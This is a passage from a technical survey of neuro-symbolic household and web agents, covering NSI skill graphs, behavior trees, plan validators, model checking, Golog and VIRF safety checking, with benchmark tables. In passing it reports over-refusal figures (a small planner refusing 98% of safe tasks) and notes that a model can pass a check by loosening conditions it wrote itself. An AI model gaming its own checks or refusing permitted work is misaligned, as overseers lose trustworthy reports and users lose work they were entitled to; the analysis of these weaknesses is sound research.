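Binding can go wrong in a similar way. The prompt that NSI uses to generate graphs includes a ready-made bind node that selects any item of the wanted type, wherever it is. This is harmless when there is only one apple, but one task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, is to put two cellphones on the sofa. Once the first phone is there, the node could select it again, and the robot would then try to take it from a drawer it is no longer in. A stricter formula like the one in node 6 avoids this, but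 the language model has to write that formula itself.

### Learning a graph from recorded runs

NSI starts from very few expert recordings: two for each of ALFWorld's six task types, one purchase in the simulated shop WebShop, and three simple runs in TextCraft, where the agent crafts Minecraft items from ingredients. A language model first splits each recording into segments that each achieve a sub-goal, such as finding an item and picking it up. For each sub-goal, NSI searches for a program that reproduces the expert's actions.

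Suppose the expert goes to the fridge from state s₀, opens it from s₁ and picks up the apple from s₂. A program is *consistent* with this run from one of these states if, started there with suitable parameters, it sends the same actions as the expert. Bind and test nodes send no actions, so the comparison skips them. The states from which this works form the program's consistency region, and NSI tries to maximise

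Σ |R| − λ|π|,

where |R| is the number of states in the region for one run, the sum is over all recorded runs, |π| is the size of the program, and λ sets how much size counts against it.

The fixed script "go to the fridge, open it, pick the apple" is consistent only from s₀. From s₁, its first action would be "go to", while the expert's was "open". A longer program that goes to the fridge only if the robot isn't there, and opens it only if it is closed, is consistent from all three states. With λ = 0.1, the script scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it counts as three nodes, and the longer program scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 if it counts as five. NSI can therefore learn "open the fridge only if it is closed" from a single run, because every later state serves as another starting point.

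The printed formula requires only that every action the program sends match the expert's. A program that sends no actions meets this requirement from every state, because it has no actions that could fail to match, and it is also the smallest program. Shao and colleagues rule this out in their description, where they require the program to reproduce the expert's subsequent actions.

There are too many possible programs to search through them all, so NSI builds one up in two stages:

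1. It writes a separate program for each run. When it finds a recorded state from which the program fails, a language model adds a branch to deal with that state.
2. It merges these programs into a shared one, starting each time with the program for the run that the shared one covers least. It accepts a merger only if the new consistency region contains all of the old one and at least one more state.

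The second rule stops NSI from forgetting what it has learned. It also means that NSI rejects a merger that gains ten states and loses one.

The language model has four operations for building and merging graphs:

- **Branching.** If one run opens the fridge and another doesn't, it inserts the test is-closed(fridge).
- **Crossover.** It copies a useful part of one graph into another and connects its inputs to the variables there.
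- **Variable lifting.** It turns a fixed object into a parameter. If one run washes an apple at a sink and another uses a basin, the new parameter can be any washing place.
- **Loop folding.** It replaces "check A, check B, check C" with a loop over a list.

Variable lifting goes beyond the evidence in the recordings. Replaying runs with a sink and a basin can't show whether a bucket also counts as a washing place, so that judgment depends on the language model's general knowledge.

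### Repair after a failure

A skill learned only from examples with open fridges has no branch for a shut one. In a new kitchen where the fridge is shut, it might stop at a failure node that returns is-closed(fridge). The language model can then suggest opening the fridge and trying again. If this works, NSI attaches the extra steps to the failure node as a trial branch, and makes the branch permanent if it consistently fixes the problem.

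If the recovery fails, NSI treats the sub-goal as unreachable from that state and changes the skill's description so that the agent won't use the skill there again. But one failed recovery is weak evidence that the sub-goal is unreachable, since the recovery plan may have been bad.

### Results with GPT-4o

Shao and colleagues compared NSI with seven other setups, all using GPT-4o. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds notes about past failures, ADaPT splits a task into smaller ones, and StateAct writes down the state before each action. *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM, 2024) turns past runs into written procedures and adds them to the agent's memory. Agent Skill Induction (ASI) stores scripts with parameters but no tests.

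| Success rate | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 85.8% | 20.0% | 62.0% |
| Reflexion | 84.3% | 23.0% | 59.0% |
| ADaPT | 67.9% | 29.0% | 72.5% |
| StateAct | 84.3% | 8.0% | 83.0% |
| ASI | 70.6% | 7.5% | 77.8% |
| AWM, offline | 88.6% | 32.2% | 66.3% |
| AWM | 91.3% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| NSI without online repair | 93.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% |
| NSI | 98.0% | 44.5% | 95.2% |

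The full system has the highest score in every column, but without repair NSI falls below the better version of AWM on WebShop (30.5% against 32.2%) and TextCraft (78.5% against 92.5%). Comparing NSI without repair to offline AWM is a fairer test of the graphs, because neither system learns during use. In that comparison, NSI leads by 4.9 points on ALFWorld and 12.2 on TextCraft, and trails by 1.7 on WebShop. Even without repair, the graphs seem to help where the environment has clear rules, but much less on WebShop.

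The difference is largest on long tasks. In Shao and colleagues' analysis, the baselines completed no tasks longer than 22 steps, while NSI completed tasks of about 50 steps. Each skill carries out about seven actions on average, so the language model has far fewer decisions to make.

The ALFWorld result is less distinctive than it looks, because *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) had already reported 98% with another neuro-symbolic agent, which NSI's comparison omits. Baseline scores also vary between papers. GPT-4o with ReAct scores 80.6% in *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) and 85.8% in NSI's comparison. That is a difference of seven tasks out of 134, while NSI's lead over AWM is about nine tasks.

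Newer models can score close to 100% on ALFWorld without NSI. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that automatically edits the prompts, tools and control code around a model. The system raised GPT-5.4's ALFWorld score from 76.9% to 97.8%, and that of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 53.0% to 97.0%. The models had two attempts per task and were tested on the same tasks that the system used for its edits, so these scores aren't directly comparable with NSI's. On WebShop, the best result was 76.0%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

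Grounding is also unusually easy in ALFWorld. Its text gives every object a unique name, such as "mug 1", so the agent doesn't have to recognise objects or keep track of which is which. WebShop requires more judgement. One of its hand-written predicates tests whether a search result meets all the customer's requirements except the price. Much of the task depends on the language model's answer to this one question, and the graph can't check it. This may be part of why NSI does worst on WebShop.

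### What "verifiable" covers

Shao and colleagues write that their representation enables "verifiable correctness". Their consistency test shows that a program reproduces recorded actions in recorded states, but not what it does in other states.

Suppose that every fridge in the recordings was shut and every cupboard was open. The tests "is r closed?" and "is r a fridge?" then reproduce the runs equally well, and they are equally short. In a kitchen with a shut cupboard, the second test would make the robot try to reach inside without opening the door. The same ambiguity arose with is-eraser and is-blue, and it can easily arise when there are only two recordings per task type. Requiring a program to reproduce the recordings can also be too strict. If the expert went to the fridge first, a program that starts with the cupboard is rejected, even if it would find the apple just as reliably.

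The consistency test also accepts a program if *some* choice of parameters makes it match. During use, a language model has to choose the skill and its parameters without knowing the right answer, and the test doesn't cover that choice.

Work on agent skills uses "verifiable" broadly. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) includes test cases and replays among the checks that a verifiable skill may have, and NSI fits that description. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses a four-level scale: unverified, declared, tested and formal. The top level requires a machine-checkable proof that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. On this scale, NSI's replay would count as testing, which is different from a proof about every path through the graph.

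The graph makes errors easier to trace because a person can read each condition and see which branch the program took and which fact sent it there. But the facts still come from a language model. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models can follow a changing situation to some extent, but that some fail after longer series of changes.

A single false fact can send the program down the wrong branch. *RM-VLM* (2026) gives the example of a simple automaton that tracks a robot's progress towards a red object. No object is present, but the VLM outputs "red". If the automaton accepts this output without checking it, it marks the task as finished.

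*RM-VLM* instead keeps a belief about which stage the task has reached. It also uses the fact that every object has both a shape and a colour, whereas the VLM reported only "red". In the example, the VLM detects 90% of the properties that are present and wrongly reports 5% of those that are absent, and the chance of being at a red object is 2 in 64. The weight for no object being here is 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037, and the weight for a red object whose shape the VLM missed is 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0024. The belief that the task is unfinished therefore stays at about 94%. If the VLM had reported both "red" and "circle", the same calculation would give about 84% for "finished". NSI keeps a single list of facts without probabilities, so a false fact takes full effect at the next test that uses it.

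### Scripts and written procedures

In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) developed ASI for websites. A typical ASI script, search_product, clicks on the search box, types the query and presses Enter. Shao and colleagues call ASI's scripts "state-blind" because they send the same actions whatever the situation.

ASI did worse than plain ReAct on ALFWorld and WebShop in NSI's comparison, but it did well in its original setting, the simulated websites of WebArena. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 40.4% of WebArena's 812 tasks, compared with 36.3% for AWM and 32.7% for the same model without learned skills. ASI likely did better there because a website's search box works the same way every time, while a fridge in ALFWorld may be open or shut.

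ASI's check is more demanding than NSI's in one respect, because the agent runs each new script on the actual site. Wang and colleagues first remove any final steps that would give the right answer even if the script didn't work. The agent then has to finish the task, and a language model judges the result. Only 15.6% of attempts to add a script passed. NSI replays recordings instead because resetting an environment to exactly the same starting state is often impossible.

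Written procedures like AWM's can contain conditions such as "if the fridge is closed, open it", but the language model has to apply them. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, tested how reliably it does so at 165 decision points in ALFWorld. They chose an action that was relevant to the task but impossible at that moment, such as opening a microwave, and repeated its key word up to eight times in the written skill without changing the skill's length. The more often the word appeared, the more strongly Qwen3.5-9B favoured the impossible action. A test node in a graph, by contrast, returns the same result however often the word appears. Even so, written skills raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate on ALFWorld from 62.7% to 90.3%.

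Similar tests can control a software agent. In *Formal Skill*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a code-repair skill that hides the editing tool until the agent has collected evidence of the fault. The skill also prevents the agent from finishing until its checks have passed.

### Rules and trees that keep checking

Logical tests in agent programs are much older than language models. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, proposed an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent always follows the first rule whose condition is true, and re-evaluates the conditions continuously. For an apple in the fridge, the program could be:

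| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| on(apple, table) | none |
| holding(apple) and at(table) | place the apple |
| holding(apple) | go to the table |
| at(fridge) and is-open(fridge) | pick the apple |
| at(fridge) | open the fridge |
| always true | go to the fridge |

Each action is supposed to make a condition higher in the list true. If this holds for every rule and at least one condition is always true, Nilsson calls the program "universal", and it always reaches its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors. (The kitchen program meets this standard only while the apple is in the fridge, in the gripper or on the table, and the gripper holds nothing else.)

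The continuous checking is the main difference from NSI. If the fridge door swings shut after the robot has opened it, "pick the apple" no longer applies, and the fifth rule makes the robot open the door again. In the NSI graph, node 3 has already tested the door, so the robot tries to pick the apple and fails.

*Behavior trees*, which came from computer games and are now common in robotics, organise this kind of checking into reusable parts. As Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, explain, the root sends a signal called a "tick" down the tree at regular intervals. Each part that receives it reports success, failure or "running". Condition nodes test a proposition and action nodes do something. Two other types do most of the organising:

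- A **sequence** runs its parts from left to right and stops when one fails or is still running. It succeeds if they all succeed.
- A **fallback** tries its parts from left to right and stops when one succeeds or is still running. It fails if they all fail.

A fallback with the parts "is the fridge open?" and "open the fridge" means "make sure the fridge is open". The robot can get the apple with a sequence of three parts: make sure it is at the fridge, make sure the fridge is open, and pick the apple. Each tick starts again from the left, so the tree detects if the door swings shut. In Colledanchise and Ögren's example, a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when someone takes the ball and puts it on the floor. At the next tick, the robot stops heading for the bin and approaches the ball again.

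All this checking requires fresh facts. If a VLM supplies them, every tick adds more queries and more chances of error. Designers can use nodes with memory, which don't repeat parts that have already succeeded, but the tree then misses some changes, as NSI's graph does. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) describes a compromise in which a VLM checks the result of each action, the robot tries up to three times, and a fallback informs the staff if it still fails.

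NSI's bind nodes choose an object, but none of the basic node types in Colledanchise and Ögren's account does this. Practical systems use shared variables or a separate branch for each place instead.

Language models can write behavior trees, but a tree that meets the formal rules may still be wrong. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, gave two models a list of a robot's skills and the permitted node types. A program then checked whether each tree was well formed and used only known skills with valid parameters. On 60 simulated tasks, 85% of the first trees from Gemma4:31b passed this check, but the robot completed only 50% of the tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 98% and 93%.

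Gemma solved 92% of the tasks with a simple sequence, such as going to the pantry and picking up the bread, but did worse on tasks that required branching. Its success rate was 33% on "search pantry, then fridge for bread" and 0% when the robot also had to put the bread on a table. Ready-made templates for such searches raised these rates to 83% and 58%.

Of Gemma's 30 failures without templates, 22 happened while the tree was running, usually because of faulty logic, such as trying to grasp something with a full gripper. The check on the tree's form couldn't catch these errors because it didn't cover what each action changes. Formal verification tools such as *BehaVerify* (2026) check the tree's behaviour.

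## Checking a program of actions before it runs

To find faulty logic in an agent's program, a checker needs the action model as well as the program, because only the action model records what each action changes. With both, it can answer four questions:

- Do each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes?
- Does the goal hold when the program ends?
- Does a forbidden condition ever arise along the way?
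- Does the program always end?

A program can pass some of these tests and fail others. An empty program, for example, has no action that could fail, breaks no rule that the starting state doesn't already break, and ends immediately, but it doesn't achieve the goal because the apple is still in the fridge. The word "verified" therefore means little unless we know which tests the program passed.

### Walking through a plan

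For a fixed list of actions, a program can answer the first two questions by computing the states one after another, as in the table for the five-step apple plan. It can also compare each state with a list of forbidden conditions. The plan always ends because the list of actions is finite. A plan with n actions passes through n + 1 states, so the check is quick even if the planner took hours to find the plan.

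Most planning competitions have used a validator called VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). A validator adds trust mainly because it should be much simpler than a planner, so people can inspect it for mistakes. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) argues that VAL has partly lost this advantage because it implements complicated rules in C++.

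Checking a plan is more complicated when its actions take time and overlap. Each action then has conditions that must hold at its start, at its end, and throughout. For example, a lift's door must stay shut while the lift moves. Two actions may begin or end at the same instant only if neither changes a fact that the other needs and neither adds a fact that the other deletes.

Abdulaziz and Koller defined valid timed plans in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their validator accepts a plan exactly when it meets the definition. Abdulaziz and Lammich had done the same for untimed plans in 2018. On plans for problems from the 2014 planning competition, the new validator always agreed with VAL. It was slower, but never needed more than a second. It also avoids one fault of VAL, which requires the user to set a minimum gap between actions and rejects valid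 plans if that gap is too large. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the PDDL files, so a misread file could still produce a wrong verdict.

### A fridge program without the test

A program with branches can take many paths, and checking one path doesn't check the others. *Model checking* covers all of them by combining the control-flow graph with the action model and exploring every reachable pair of a node and a state.

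Suppose that someone writes this program for the kitchen and forgets to test whether the fridge is closed:

| Node | Content | Next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test: on(apple, table) | yes: 6, no: 2 |
| 2 | goto(table, fridge) | 3 |
| 3 | pick(apple, fridge) | 4 |
| 4 | goto(fridge, table) | 5 |
| 5 | place(apple, table) | 6 |
| 6 | End | |

The robot starts at the table with an empty gripper. The apple may be on the table or in the fridge, and the fridge may be open or shut, which gives four starting states. The user adds a rule: never pick from a closed container. In *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic, the rule is

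G (next-action-is-pick(x, y) → is-open(y)).

The checker starts from node 1 in each of the four states and follows the arrows:

| Apple | Fridge | Nodes visited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the table | shut | 1, 6 | ends with the goal true |
| on the table | open | 1, 6 | ends with the goal true |
| in the fridge | open | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | ends with the goal true |
| in the fridge | shut | 1, 2, 3 | pick comes next, but is-open(fridge) is missing |

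The last row is a *counterexample*, a specific run that breaks the rule, and a person can see the fault directly in it. Someone who tested the program only in kitchens with open fridges would never have seen this fault.

The author repairs the program by adding two nodes between nodes 2 and 3. Node 2a tests is-open(fridge) and goes to node 3 if it is true. Otherwise it goes to node 2b, which opens the fridge and continues to node 3. On a second run the checker finds 14 reachable pairs and no violation, and every path ends with the apple on the table. The paths for the open and the shut fridge reach node 3 in the same state, so the checker explores the rest of the program only once.

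In this kitchen the rule repeats a precondition of pick, so the faulty program also fails the applicability test. The repetition is useful if whoever wrote the action model forgot that precondition, because the action would then count as applicable everywhere and only the separate rule would reveal the problem.

### Rules about later moments, and loops

Some rules concern more than one moment. "Whenever the fridge is open, it is eventually shut" is

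G (is-open(fridge) → F ¬is-open(fridge)).

To check this rule, the checker has to keep track of any unmet obligation. It can split "eventually shut" into "shut now, or eventually shut from the next step on". If the fridge is still open, the second half carries over to the next state, and an obligation left over at the end is a violation. The checker therefore explores triples of a node, a state and the part of the rule still to be met. The repaired program breaks this rule from three of its four starting states. No change to the program can fix this, because the kitchen still has no "close" action.

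A program with loops may never end. Suppose that after node 2b opens the fridge, the program returns to node 2a to test the door again. If opening always works, the loop runs at most once. But if the action model allows the door to swing shut immediately, the exploration can return to node 2a with the same facts as before. The checker has then found a run that can go on forever, and it returns the cycle and the path leading into it.

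### How large the search gets

With n possible facts, there are 2ⁿ possible states. The apple kitchen has seven facts and the first program has six nodes, so there are 6 × 2⁷ = 768 pairs of a node and a state, of which only 12 are reachable. In the kitchen with twenty loose items and ten containers, the 200 possible inside(x, y) facts alone allow 2²⁰⁰ states, about 10⁶⁰. Even if each item is in one container or none, there are still 11²⁰ arrangements, about 7 × 10²⁰. A checker can't list them all, so practical tools represent large sets of states with compact formulas or build only the parts of the search that matter.

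Making a program longer adds much less computation than adding variables does. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli (2025) prove in *Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* that the graph of a program grows only in proportion to the program's length. But each variable can refer to any object, so three variables and thirty objects multiply the number of combinations by 30³ = 27,000.

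### Golog

The programs in that proof are written in *Golog*, a language that Levesque and colleagues introduced in 1997. It is based on the *situation calculus*, a form of first-order logic for reasoning about actions. A Golog program can leave choices open, and an interpreter then searches for choices that make the whole program succeed. Fetching the apple could look like this:

```
π r. ( goto(table, r);
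       ( is-open(r)? | open(r) );
       pick(apple, r);
       goto(r, table) );
place(apple, table)
```

The symbol π means "choose some object", the question mark marks a test, and the bar separates two alternatives. If the apple is in a shut fridge, pick is impossible when the interpreter chooses the cupboard for r, and the test is-open(r) fails when it chooses the fridge. The interpreter must therefore choose the fridge and open(r). The program is a compromise between a script, in which the author makes every choice, and a planning problem, in which the author makes none. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* describes running such high-level programs as a promising alternative to ordinary planning.

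As in the original STRIPS, the starting situation can include "either-or" statements. The program's meaning is defined in the same logic. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) points out that the program can therefore be verified without building a separate model of it.

With this expressive power, no checker can always give the right answer if the number of objects is unlimited. Facts about the objects can then serve as the memory of a general-purpose computer, so such a checker would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Early work on verifying Golog relied on hand-written proofs, and an automatic system from 2008 could run forever.

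Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, list three restrictions that together make verification *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer:

- Formulas use at most two variables, although they may count, as in "at most twenty things are in the fridge".
- Which objects an action affects may depend on other predicates, but never in a circle. Moving a briefcase moves whatever is inside it, which is allowed as long as being inside doesn't depend in turn on location.
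- The program names the objects in its actions and doesn't use π to choose them.

Dropping any one of the three restrictions makes the problem undecidable again. The third rules out the apple program above as written, but if there are only a cupboard and a fridge, one could replace π with two alternatives, one for each.

Verification is also decidable for bounded theories, which limit how many objects the facts may describe in any one situation (*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, 2015). The total number of objects over time can still be infinite, so a theory could cover a kitchen that receives new groceries forever but never holds more than a hundred items. Programs that test an agent's probabilities, such as "if the fridge is open with probability above 0.9", are harder to verify. Liu showed in 2022 that verifying certain probabilistic properties of such programs is undecidable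 even when the effects of actions are very simple.

### Finding choices that always work

Newer methods treat an unfinished program as a game between the agent and its environment. In the version by De Giacomo and colleagues, the agent chooses the next action, the objects that fill its variables and the branch of the program to follow, and the environment chooses the action's outcome. A winning strategy makes the program finish whatever the outcomes are.

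A checker can find such a strategy by working backwards. It first marks every pair of node and state at which the program may stop. It then marks each pair from which the agent has an action whose possible outcomes all lead to marked pairs, and repeats this step until nothing changes. If the starting pair is marked, the agent can force the program to finish. If the fridge door may swing shut every time, the pairs before the opening are never marked, because one outcome always leads back to the start of the loop. Those pairs do get marked if the door can swing shut only once in the model.

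Hofmann and Claßen let the environment act several times in a row. In their example, a robot serves coffee while customers may order at any moment, and the robot may drop a cup. Their method finds a policy that also obeys a temporal rule, if one exists under the three restrictions. It ignores runs in which the environment goes on acting forever. De Giacomo and colleagues say that this method scales poorly and present theirs as simpler, but they give theorems and no running times. The underlying problem is hard for any method, since even without objects and variables, the time needed to find a strategy for a temporal rule can grow doubly exponentially with the rule's length.

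*IndiGolog*, a later member of the family, doesn't need a complete strategy before it starts. It alternates between sensing, planning and acting, and it can respond to events that the agent didn't cause. Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos (2026), in *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems*, propose using it to coordinate language models. Their example is a system for scheduling meetings:

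1. An IndiGolog program decides whom to contact, and when to move on.
2. A language model reads each reply and returns three lists: the times at which the person is available, the times they prefer, and the times they could manage if necessary.
3. A conventional solver picks the meeting time.

A logic program controls the order of events, so the interpreter can search for a run that breaks a rule, such as one where the system picks a time before it has every important participant's constraints. The program receives the language model's lists as outside events, so the search can show that the system processed Anna's email before choosing Tuesday, but not that Anna is free on Tuesday. Banihashemi and colleagues report no experiments and say the accuracy of language models is an open question.

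### Checking a language model's plan against safety rules

The Golog methods start from a program that a person wrote. In VIRF, the Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework, a language model writes the plan, and a logical checker sends it back with an explanation if it breaks a safety rule. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, express the rules in OWL, a standard language for defining classes of things. One rule defines an unsafe microwave m roughly as

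is-on(m) ∧ ∃x (inside(x, m) ∧ is-metal(x)).

The checker simulates the plan step by step. After each step, a reasoning program called Pellet works out everything that follows from the current facts and the rules, and the checker looks for anything that falls into an unsafe class. In one example the plan puts a pot of soup into a microwave, closes the door and turns it on. The first six steps pass. At the seventh, the microwave is on and the pot is inside. The facts don't include the pot's material, but a general rule says that all pots are metal, so Pellet classifies the microwave as unsafe. (A ceramic pot would fail too.)

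The language model then gets a report in plain words with the step, the rule, the facts that triggered the rule and a suggested correction. In the example, the model pours the soup into a glass bowl and heats that. It can also give up on the task.

The check covers preconditions and forbidden conditions but not the goal. Pellet takes one to two seconds per step, which is acceptable before acting but too slow for reacting to events. To save time, VIRF first computes all the intermediate states, which is fast, and then checks them in parallel.

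Gemini 2.5 drafted 124 rules from passages in about forty safety documents and listed the sentences each rule was based on. Three experts accepted 63 unchanged, edited 29 and rejected 32, and the whole process took two days. Wu and colleagues added 9 rules about actions and 13 common-sense rules that they wrote by hand, for a total of 114.

They tested VIRF on 210 simulated kitchen tasks, some of them unsafe, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner and scene descriptions that a person had corrected:

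| | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Unsafe tasks not refused | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| With written reasoning | 9.8% | 59.1% | 35.4% | 14.4% |
| With a second model as critic | 7.6% | 57.3% | 28.6% | 18.9% |
| Alone, all rules in the prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| VIRF, drafted rules only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 31.9% | 15.5% |
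| VIRF, hand-written rules only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| VIRF, rejection without reasons | 0.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
| VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

The planner abandoned a third of the safe tasks when its plans were rejected without explanation, but a fifth when it was given reasons. It needed only 1.1 rounds of correction on average.

The case for the logical checker itself is weaker. Translating the rules into English and putting them in the prompt reduced hazardous plans to 0.9%, which is at most about two plans in this test. Most of the safety gain also came from the handwritten rules. The 92 drafted rules alone did little better than no rules, at least on these tasks. More than a quarter of them concern food hygiene and chemicals, and the simulator has no raw meat or realistic bottle of bleach.

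The 0% figure also depends on how hazards were labeled. Wu and colleagues wrote the rules and also corrected the benchmark's safety labels, for example by marking every task that involves microwaving a whole potato as unsafe. The rules and labels are therefore likely to agree more than they would if another team had done the labeling. Even so, with the weaker planner Qwen-72B, 1.3% of VIRF's final plans were hazardous. VIRF releases only plans that pass its check, so presumably the rules missed those hazards. With the still smaller Qwen-7B, VIRF had no hazardous plans, but it also completed no tasks and refused 98% of the safe ones.

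OWL uses the *open-world assumption*, under which a missing fact is unknown rather than false. Wu and colleagues consider this essential for safety, because a planner under the closed-world assumption would treat a liquid as non-flammable if nobody had listed it as flammable. But their checking procedure returns "safe" whenever Pellet can't derive a danger, so a missing fact can let a dangerous plan through here too. They cover some of these cases with extra rules, one of which flags an object of unknown material in a running microwave. For the cases that remain, they give the example of a cat in a microwave, which the checker would allow unless a rule covers living things.

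A separate test used scene descriptions damaged in three ways: a plate was listed as both plastic and metal, a cleaning liquid was marked as unknown, and a knife was left out. VIRF never went ahead with a hazardous plan. However, the knife was a tool the plan needed, so the test did not cover the more dangerous omission, which is leaving out a hazard such as the bottle of bleach beside the ammonia.

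### Checking plans at two levels

Long tasks are harder for a language model to plan in one go. *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio, 2025) describes a system, HVR, in which the model first writes a short list of larger steps, such as "pour wine into the cup", and then expands each one into basic actions. HVR also looks up the properties and current state of the relevant objects in a database, so the model doesn't have to read a description of the whole kitchen.

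A simple program inserts any missing movements. For instance, if the plan is to pick up a tomato and put it on the counter, the program adds steps for going to the tomato and then to the counter. A validator based on PDDL then simulates the plan and reports the first step that fails and the condition it violates, and the language model corrects the plan.

The researchers wrote the preconditions and effects of the basic actions by hand. There are too many possible larger steps to do this for each one, so the language model writes their conditions. When a list of larger steps fails the check, the model is told to change these conditions, not the steps. With the small model Phi-3-mini, such corrections raised the share of larger steps that passed from 47% to 74%, but a model can raise this share by loosening the conditions it wrote. The check on the basic actions is more meaningful because the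 model has to change the plan to pass it.

Petruzzellis and colleagues tested the system on twelve simulated kitchen tasks, from serving wine (8 steps) to preparing a complex plate of food (41 steps). They measured how far each plan got before its first mistake, as a share of a correct reference plan:

| | Phi-3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.7% | 94.2% |
| Without verification | 54.3% | 49.0% |
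| Without the database lookup | 18.6% | 85.3% |
| Without the larger steps | 19.9% | 30.2% |
| Database lookup only | 17.7% | 23.7% |
| Language model alone | 11.8% | 17.7% |

Verification added 45 percentage points for Gemini but only 5 for Phi-3, probably because an error report helps only a model that can correct the error. Both models are old, and with twelve tasks, one task can change an average by eight points.

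The full system's plans were also longer. With Gemini, they had on average about twice as many steps as the reference plans, compared with about a third more without verification. A validator accepts unnecessary steps as long as their preconditions hold, and the corrections may have added some.

Gemini without the database lookup shows most clearly why applicability and the goal need separate checks. After correction, every step of every plan passed the validator, yet the plans followed the reference for only 85% of its length on average. Some of the differences may be harmless alternatives, but a robot can also carry out a valid sequence of actions and make the wrong meal.

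## Restricting generation to executable actions

A language model planning the apple task may leave out the step of opening the fridge. If a planner does the searching instead, it adds that step itself. If a checker reads the finished plan, as in VIRF and HVR, it reports that is-open(fridge) is missing and the model tries again. A program can also prevent the error while the model is still writing, by updating the state as each action is written and blocking the word "pick" until the fridge is open.

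### A planner or a checker beside the model

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the search to a planner. GPT-4 translates a task from English into a PDDL problem file, Fast Downward finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English. For each kind of task, a person has to write the domain file and supply one example description with its problem file. The method solved 97 of 140 tasks, 20 from each of seven domains, while GPT-4 solved 24 when it wrote the plans itself. Without the example, the method solved none. Most failures came from faulty problem files. For instance, in a floor-painting domain, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles are connected, and the planner solved none of the 20 tasks.

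Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued for a checker instead. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and a set of "critics" test it. If the plan fails a test, the model receives feedback and tries again. For a PDDL task, the critic can be the validator VAL, and other critics can check constraints that few planners handle, such as a travel budget. Accepted plans are as reliable as the critics, but the model may never propose an acceptable one. With VAL as critic, this loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. With the names of the actions and objects disguised, it solved about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

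The critic has to be a separate program. In an experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 judged its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, and the extra rounds worsened its results because it passed over correct solutions it had already found.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM-Modulo on four scheduling benchmarks, with up to ten rounds per task. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3% to 40% on planning trips through several cities, and from 8% to 24% on a harder travel benchmark. In the other 76% of tasks on the harder benchmark, no itinerary passed the critics.

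### Exploring before planning

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, apply the constraint while the model generates its output. Their agent does household tasks in a simulator, seeing only through a first-person camera. It explores until it has the facts it needs, then plans without further images.

During exploration, a VLM receives the current picture, the names of the objects to find, the facts established so far and a record of earlier attempts. It proposes new facts and chooses a skill: go to a place, open or close something, look more closely, or stop. A conventional program, the controller, decides which skills to offer and can, for example, leave out places the agent has already inspected.

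The controller also decides which proposed facts to accept. It adds a relation such as inside(apple, fridge) to the state only if the agent has located the object from several viewpoints or if a successful interaction supports the relation. The "look" skill can interact with the object by picking it up and putting it back. In a simulator, a request to pick up an apple fails if no apple is within reach, so this is a much stronger test than asking the VLM again. An unsupported or contradictory proposal can lead to another inspection, but the controller doesn't record it as a fact. It records the effects of an action only after the action has succeeded.

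Exploration ends when the controller has every object and relation the task needs, when the VLM ends it, or when the agent runs out of steps. The result is a list of facts and a binding from each name to an object in the simulator. Unlike RoVLaP, the agent keeps no probabilities, so it treats the list as certain from then on.

### Blocking impossible actions

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Constrained decoding* sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Programmers often use it to make a model produce well-formed code or data, where the permitted tokens depend only on the text so far. In Albinhassan and colleagues' system, the permitted tokens also depend on the state the plan has reached.

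Let A(s) be the set of actions whose preconditions hold in state s:

A(s) = {a : pre(a) ⊆ s}.

Suppose that the model has already written part of an action, u. A token v is permitted exactly when u followed by v is the beginning of the name of some action in A(s). If p(v) is the model's original probability, the new one is
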